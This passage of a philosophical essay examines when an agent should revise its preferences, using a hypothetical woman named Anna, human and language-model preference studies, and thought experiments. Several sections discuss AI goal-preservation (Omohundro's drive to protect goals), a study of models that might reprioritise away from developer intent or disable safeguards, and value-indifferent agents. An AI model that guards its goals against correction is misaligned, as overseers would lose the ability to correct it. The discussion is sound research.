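That last result supports the view that preferences are constructed, since a false belief about an earlier choice seems to have influenced a later one. The other results mainly show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. They may have other explanations, since people may have had little preference between the two faces, and some may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it.

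Anna's position is different because she cares a great deal about the hidden manager and nobody has tampered with her answers. But she could probably explain her verdict fluently whether or not the reasons she gave had led her to it. Her actions before the conversation are better evidence than her explanation.

### Do language models have preferences to revise?

Researchers need to know whether a language model has stable preferences before asking whether reflection changes them. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested this by comparing what models say they like with what they choose.

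The researchers first asked several of Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, wording the question in three slightly different ways and asking each version 100 times per model. Another model picked out the recurring themes. The researchers then built a virtual house with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held messages about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism or belittling remarks. A model first toured the house and saw the first 25 words of every letter. It could then move around and read whatever it chose. In later runs the researchers attached costs and rewards to its choices.

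A second experiment used a questionnaire that psychologists give to people about autonomy, purpose in life and similar topics. The researchers varied the prompts without changing their meaning and checked whether the answers stayed the same.

The models' stated preferences matched their behaviour fairly well, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Their questionnaire answers were less consistent. Changes to the questionnaire that kept its meaning generally altered the answers, although the answers showed some specific patterns and did not vary purely at random.

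These results favour neither discovery nor construction, because the experiments didn't test reconsideration. A model that leaves its favourite room when staying becomes expensive shows how it weighs the topic against the cost, but it may not have changed its mind about the topic. Tagliabue and Dung also acknowledge that they assume a model's choices reflect its preferences, rather than a trained tendency to please people or a safeguard added by its developers. They leave open whether models have preferences in any more demanding sense.

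An earlier study, from 2024, came closer to the question by proposing how language models might later have trouble with reflective stability. A system is reflectively stable if it would not switch off its own safeguards given the chance, and many proposals for making AI systems safe depend on this. Language models have not obviously had trouble with it so far, so researchers disagree about how much it matters. In the proposed scenario, a model working on a task steps back and asks whether the task still deserves priority. If its preferences are also unstable, it might settle on new priorities that its developers did not intend.

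The researchers built a preliminary test for each part of this account. One measured how readily models step back when priorities seem to have changed, and the other measured how unstable their preferences are. Larger and more capable models of the time stepped back more readily and had less stable preferences.

This suggests that more capable systems don't always have more settled preferences. A more capable model might be less stable because it thinks of more considerations and revises its view in response, as a thoughtful person would, or because it picks up on small differences in wording that have nothing to do with the options. Revising a view in response to new considerations could involve either discovering a preference or constructing one, while reacting to irrelevant wording would involve neither. The study also reports an association across models from 2024, which may not hold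 for the much more capable models available in 2026. Tagliabue and Dung have since added evidence about the effects of wording and about how well models' choices match what they say, but their experiments do not measure what happens when a model reconsiders its preferences.

### What a test of finer detail would need

None of these experiments, with people or models, isolates the effect of describing an option in more detail. The subjects in Osnabrück read arguments, those in Ohio saw their own inconsistencies, and Hsee's subjects compared options whose features he had already stated.

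This would be hard to test, because a more detailed description usually also gives people new information. If an experimenter tells people that a happy world would depend on a drug in the water, they learn which kind of happy world is on offer, and may like it less for that reason alone. To avoid this, the experimenter could describe several ways in which everyone might become happy without saying which would happen. One group would rate the value of universal happiness before and after reading these descriptions. A second group would read an irrelevant text of the same length between ratings, and a third would just answer twice. If the first group's ratings fell on average and the others' did not, people would have violated London and Mohseni's reflection principle, which requires them to allow in advance for what they would think of the details.

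A fall of this kind would not show whether people had discovered their values or formed new ones. To find that out, the experimenter would also have to vary the order of the descriptions.

One advantage of using language models in such a test is that an experimenter can start a fresh conversation with the same model as often as necessary and give it the descriptions in every possible order. The experimenter would need many wordings of each description, though, because if a model's answers vary with the phrasing, the details might seem to have changed its preferences.

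## Which revisions should an agent accept?

An agent that judges everything by its present goals seems to have a good reason never to change them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described protecting its goals as one of the tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would then work against everything it now wants, so its present goals give it a reason to keep the arsonist away.

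Suppose an agent has the utility function u and could replace it with another, v. If it keeps u, it will later choose a, the option with the highest value according to u. If it switches, it will choose b, the option with the highest value according to v. No option scores higher on u than a, so u(a) is at least as great as u(b). Switching therefore cannot increase utility as measured by u, and may greatly reduce it.

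An agent's goals are reflectively stable if it would choose to keep them even when it could replace them. Stability doesn't make goals good. If the arsonist succeeded in changing the agent's goal, the agent would protect the new goal as carefully as it had protected the old one.

The argument seems to give Anna a reason not to reflect. Reflection might change what she wants, and any real change looks like a loss by her present values.

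### Where the argument stops applying

The argument assumes that the agent foresees how the switch would affect its later choices and judges those choices by its present goals. An agent reliably protects its goals only if it does both. It might change its goals by accident if it ignored the effects of the switch, and it might adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies if it judged the future by the goals it would have then.

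The argument also assumes that a goal affects the world only through its holder's later choices, but other people respond to an agent's goals too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) so that others can trust it in a bargain. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than the part is ever likely to justify. And some agents have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

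Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, defends a general rule for such cases, that you should change a preference whenever having a different one would better satisfy the present one. In his example, you want as many of Macintosh's marbles as you can get, and he is tired of guarding them. He offers you five if you come to want exactly five. If you keep your present preference, you get none, so you would satisfy it better by replacing it.

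Macintosh then changes the offer so that you get five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. By your present preference you should still accept, since five is more than none, even though you will wish you didn't have them. He accepts this result. Someone might object that a prudent person considers her future preferences too. He replies that a person who now prefers films to a house, but will prefer the house when she is fifty, cannot act on both rankings when they conflict, so she has to act on the one she has now.

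These are exceptions to the argument, but they don't give Anna a reason to reflect. In each, the agent trades one goal for another to get something, without having to think the old goal through.

Anna has a better reason if she doesn't fully know what her goals are. Omohundro expects a machine to clarify its goals before it modifies itself, because its later versions will need a clear statement of what to serve. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. If Anna's preference already settles how she should judge the hidden manager, finding out what it implies leaves the preference intact and helps her act on it. If it doesn't, she has no verdict to defend. The puzzle remains for settled details that reflection might overturn, and Anna often can't tell beforehand whether she is about to examine one.

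### Wanting to change without knowing how

An online exchange about whether values can get better suggests one way an agent could decide which revisions to accept. One participant said that he would not want an antagonist to change his values but would welcome a change that came from long thought. Another said this made no sense, because anyone who wants his values to change just has conflicting values, like a dieter whose mind wants to eat less and whose body wants to eat more.

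Wanting one's values to change in a certain way can mean wanting a specific change or wanting the change to come about by certain means. Nobody can consistently prefer a specific change in values that she does not already endorse. Someone who wholeheartedly preferred to eat more fish would already be eating more of it. But a person can prefer to eat more of whatever foods are recommended in good nutritional studies that she hasn't read. This preference is about the means, so she can hold it without knowing where it will lead.

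It works for food because she has a separate standard for judging the studies. Suppose she wants to be healthy. Before she reads anything, she can say that a good study should follow enough people for long enough and compare them with similar people who ate something else. If the good studies show that lentils are healthier than fish and she comes to prefer lentils, the change serves a goal she already had. It would be a mistake by her present values to refuse to read the studies because they might turn her against fish.

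The participant who gave the example said it applied only to things people want as a means and to ultimate values that conflict. He thought this still covered a lot, and asked how many people could state a consistent set of ultimate values.

Suppose Anna now decides to adopt whatever view of happiness the good arguments she has not yet heard would support. She can require a good argument to have no false statements, invalid steps or misleading omissions, which rules out many arguments. But an argument that contentment matters more than running one's own life also needs a premise about what matters, and she was hoping to learn from the argument which premises of that kind to accept. If she defines a good argument as one that would convince her after proper reflection, she faces the same problem in defining proper reflection.

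Even the studies can have this problem. If fish lengthens life but lentils make dinners happier, researchers could measure both effects and still be unable to tell her how many happier dinners a year of life is worth. Her preference for a method can guide her only as far as she can judge the method without already knowing what the answer should be.

Designers who want an agent to accept revisions could instead make it indifferent to them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent that neither blocks nor encourages changes to its values, at least in situations its programmers have provided for. It pursues its old values before the change and its new ones afterwards. Designers can produce this indifference by compensating the agent for the difference in expected score. If it expects 10 without the change and 4 with it, they can credit it with 6 when the change happens.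 But the agent would accept a corruption as readily as a correction, so somebody else has to decide which changes are good.

### The advice of a better-informed self

Several philosophers have proposed that Anna should consult an improved version of herself. In 1986 Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want them to want in their actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

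The adviser's wishes for Lonnie count, not his wishes for himself. A fully informed Lonnie would have no use for a guidebook, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to buy one.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces such full-information accounts back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed judging two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls are among the philosophers who later developed or endorsed them. On these accounts, a person's informed preference for an option makes it good for them, rather than indicating that it already was.

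Railton's account concerns what is good for Anna, but she is worried about a world full of other people, so she needs a theory with wider scope, such as Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, what is right is what someone's present way of making decisions would lead to if she knew more, considered more arguments, and understood herself better. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because she would ask for it if she knew what was there. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, sincerely believing that she acts out of goodness, might stop if she saw how much her campaign was driven by bitterness towards the people who wear them.

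On this theory, Anna's present mind already fixes the answer, but she doesn't know it, much as she doesn't know a remote digit of pi. A pill that made her approve of murder would change her judgment without making murder right. The theory would solve the puzzle about reflection. By her present values, she should think, because thinking gives her evidence about a standard those values already imply, and she should refuse the pill.

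But the extrapolation must include valid arguments and exclude things that merely change her mind. Arbital gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks a human brain, and proposes to separate the two by conditions the person herself would endorse. So Anna's difficulty over what counts as a good argument comes up again in the theory that was supposed to settle it.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. People replace a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch concludes that improving desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track something independent of them.

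Sobel answers that desires are about options, and a person who misunderstands an option has not yet responded to it. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but enjoy it once they try it. Sobel draws a comparison with a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers do not need to know which flavour ought to win. They clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful.

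This seems a good reason to make sure that Anna understands what life under the hidden manager would be like. It is a weaker reason for the other improvements in Yudkowsky's list, because giving Anna more self-control, or strengthening one of her motives against another, does more than show her what an option is like.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

In a 1994 paper, Sobel himself doubted that one adviser could have all the information such accounts require. To know what a life is like from the inside, the adviser may have to live it, and some lives can be experienced only by someone who hasn't lived certain others. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society holds. An adviser who has also been a jazz musician in Chicago can't have that experience, because she already knows some of those options.

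If the adviser tries the lives one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next. She might instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember a sheltered life with a mind that is no longer sheltered, and her verdict could reflect the shock of remembering so many lives at once.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. How a person experiences a life depends on her character, so a timid sailor and a bold one would experience the same voyage very differently. An adviser able to appreciate every life from the inside would need incompatible traits. She would hardly be Anna any more, and Anna could reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should have authority over her.

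A defender can reply that Anna rarely needs a comparison of every life. To choose between two schemes for her town, she needs only an adviser who understands both, just as Lonnie needed only one fact about milk. This reply works for many practical decisions, but it gives up the promise of a complete ranking. If a different adviser handled each comparison, one might prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

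Railton's account also partly avoids the objection that the adviser is a stranger. The adviser has to judge what Anna should want in Anna's position, so she can allow for the difference between their characters, as a seasoned sailor can advise a timid one to stay near the coast. Rosati later proposed that the conditions for improving a person should be ones that person would care about in ordinary favourable circumstances. That gives Anna a reason to listen, but it relies on the standards she has before she is improved.

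### When better-informed selves disagree

Anna could become better informed in many ways. She might read everything ever written about happiness before talking to anyone, or she might start by living for a century among people very unlike her. Critics of idealisation argue that these better-informed versions of her could end up with different values, and that nothing would then show which values should count as Anna's.

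If what Anna knows about the managed world doesn't settle how she should weigh contentment against self-rule, it is hard to see how more facts would. Two advisers could know everything and still weigh the two differently, so the facts wouldn't determine which adviser is right. We also can't choose the adviser who gives the correct weights, since on these accounts the adviser's preferences are supposed to determine which weights are correct.

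Anna's present attitudes might determine the adviser instead. Perhaps she trusts slow discussion among friends more than solitary reading. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about managers, or prefer a different method after a bad night's sleep. Relying only on her present view of methods would also treat that view as infallible, yet if slow discussion led her to stop caring about her brother, she would probably conclude that something was wrong with the discussion.

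Anna could correct her view of which method to use by asking which one an improved version of herself would choose, but then she needs to know which improvement to start with. She could also accept only methods that she would endorse after using them. This rules out very little, because a process that left her caring only about paperclips could also leave her grateful for having gone through it.

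Nobody has shown whether the improved Annas would all agree in the end, but even partial agreement would be useful. If they disagree about voluntary drugs but all reject a world full of pointless suffering, Anna can be confident in rejecting that world and treat the question of drugs as open. Philosophers tolerate vagueness elsewhere. For example, the word "bald" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person can have.

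Horne, a philosopher at Cambridge, looks for a solution that doesn't need agreement. He considers a democratic arrangement among the ideal selves and one modelled on trusteeship, then argues that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority. He presents this as a tidied-up version of how some reflective people already deliberate. Free choice removes the deadlock, but it means Anna could choose an adviser because that adviser approves of the drug. Her choice would then give her no independent check on her wish to approve of it.

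One could also argue that Anna should reflect as though all the advisers would agree. If they would agree, she gains by finding out what they would say. If they wouldn't, every result is as good as any other, so she loses nothing. This argument is persuasive for someone whose values are mostly open. But if Anna already cares deeply that people run their own lives, a somewhat arbitrary process could make her lose that concern, and by her present values the loss would be real.

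### The same arguments in two orders

Such disagreements could arise without any mistake. Suppose Anna scores worlds from 0 to 10 for happiness and for self-rule, and gives the two equal weight. The managed world scores 10 for happiness and 0 for self-rule, and the present world scores 4 and 6, so each is worth 5 to her overall.

She is about to hear two arguments. One is that miserable people cannot make much use of their freedom, so happiness should count for more. It persuades her only if she gives happiness at least half the weight when she hears it, and it then shifts 20 percentage points of weight from self-rule to happiness. The other is that people who never run their own lives lose the ability to tell what makes them happy. It persuades her only if she gives self-rule at least half the weight when she hears it, and it then shifts 20 points the other way.

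| Which argument she hears first | Final weights (happiness, self-rule) | Managed world | Present world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 70%, 30% | 7 | 4.6 |
| Self-rule | 30%, 70% | 3 | 5.4 |

Whichever argument Anna hears first changes how she weighs things, so the other looks weak to her even if she hears it again. Depending on the order, she ends up wanting either the managed world or the present one, although she hears the same arguments either way and never reasons badly by the standards she has at each step.

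As with her ranking of the town projects, she could go back to her original weights and consider both arguments together. Both would then persuade her, and the shifts would cancel, leaving her weights unchanged. This assumes that her original weights are the right ones for judging both arguments. Each of the later Annas could object that she has since learned better.

Her original preference doesn't favour either later self, since one would bring about the managed world, the other would keep the present one, and she valued both worlds at 5. Suppose instead that the present world scores 8 for self-rule, making it worth 6 to her at the start. The order still determines her final choice, because if she heard the happiness argument first, she would end up valuing the present world at 5.2 and the managed world at 7. But her original preference now favours the present world, so by that preference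 she should hear the self-rule argument first or hear neither argument. If a coin decided the order, her expected value by her original weights would be 5.5, less than the 6 she already has.

But when she chooses the order for that reason, she protects her original verdict, in line with Omohundro's argument, and the two arguments can no longer correct it. In this example, she can use her original preference to choose between the results only when it already ranks the worlds they lead to.

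The thresholds make the example artificial, since real arguments rarely lose all their force when a listener's priorities shift. But people find an appeal to freedom more persuasive when they already care about freedom, and the same sort of divergence could build up over many conversations.

### Four criteria for a revision

Neither Anna's original preference nor an ideal adviser can always determine which revisions she should accept, so she might use more practical criteria. She could accept a revision if she endorses it both before and after it happens, if she would have reached it whatever order she heard the arguments in, if nobody manipulated her into it, or if she can undo it later. The table applies these criteria to four changes.

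| Revision | Endorsed before and after | Same in any order | Free of manipulation | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good studies convince Anna to eat lentils | Yes | Yes, if she weighs them all | Yes | Yes |
| The argument for happiness, heard first, wins her over | Yes, if she approved of listening | No | Yes | If she will reconsider |
| A secret pill makes her approve of drugging everyone | Only afterwards | Yes | No | If someone else gives her the antidote |
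| She becomes a parent and comes to value a quieter life | Perhaps | Unknown | Usually | The new values perhaps, parenthood no |

Requiring endorsement both before and after a revision rules out the pill, which Anna would approve of only after taking it, and the second marble bargain, which you would approve of only beforehand. Before a revision, Anna can usually judge only the process, since she doesn't yet know the conclusion. If she also had to approve of the conclusion in advance, she could hardly learn anything from an argument that surprised her.

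Under this rule, someone with bad values can block their own improvement. A man who hates his neighbours, and would hate any process that might make him stop, could never accept the change that would most improve him. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* suggests a less strict rule. A person who wonders whether to become a parent decides on behalf of her past, present and future selves, and should combine their values, perhaps giving her present ones extra weight. Past selves may deserve a say because their sacrifices put her where she is. No single self can then block a change, but anyone who could create a future self with convenient values would also gain that self's support. The prospective parent therefore has to decide which future selves should count before she can combine their values.

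Checking whether the order matters would catch the two arguments about happiness, but not the pill, which has the same effect whenever it is taken. Checking every order is also demanding, since five arguments can come in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Anna can't start afresh for each order, as a language model can.

A strict version of the criterion would also rule out much of what people value most. Anna loves the town she grew up in, but if she had grown up in another town, she would have loved that one instead. Few people regard this as a reason for her to stop loving it. Requiring stability across different orders makes more sense for claims about how everyone should live than for attachments to particular people and places.

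To recognise manipulation, Anna can ask whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. If a speaker could as easily have talked her into the opposite view, his success gives her no reason to hold one view over the other. But her attachment to her home town would also fail this test, and some dangerous influences would pass it. A novel might turn altruists into egoists through its particular story, without false statements or bad logic. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say it had improved her judgement.

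Anna can also ask whether her new view would survive learning how it came about. The campaigner against green shoes would give up her cause if she saw that it came from her own bitterness. But the converted egoist might read a full account of the novelist's methods and feel grateful. So Anna would do better to apply this test in advance, by asking to see the methods before she exposes herself to them. She would then miss some experiences that work only on people who don't know what is coming, including many honest novels.

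Accepting only reversible changes relies least on Anna's judgement, because she can accept a change without being sure it is right. But an antidote is no use if the pill removes her wish to take it. For a change to be reversible in practice, someone who hasn't changed must be able to reverse it, or Anna must have agreed to a review beforehand. Either arrangement gives a friend or her former self power over the later Anna, and they may undo an improvement. Some valuable changes can't be made reversible at all. For example, a parent can't try having a child for a year, and a friendship is worth much less if one friend is always ready to leave.

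How much each criterion matters depends on the case. Manipulation can produce sincere approval afterwards, and it can lead to the same result in every order, so Anna should check for it before she gives much weight to her approval or to getting the same result in every order. If a revision involves no manipulation but depends on the order, reversibility matters more, because she has reason to think she could as easily have reached a different preference. And if she is only deciding what to eat, the effort of further checking will soon outweigh anything she could gain, for the same reason that she stopped examining her options.

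Suppose the arguments about happiness win Anna over and she now wants her town to hire a professional manager. Nobody has deceived her, but she suspects that she would have decided differently if she had heard the arguments in the other order. She could support a one-year trial, write down beforehand which results would count as failure, and ask that the manager stay only if the residents vote for it again. If the manager is bad, the town loses a year. If a year of management makes people stop caring whether they run their own lives, the vote will not reveal it, so she might also ask a neighbouring town to judge the results against her list.
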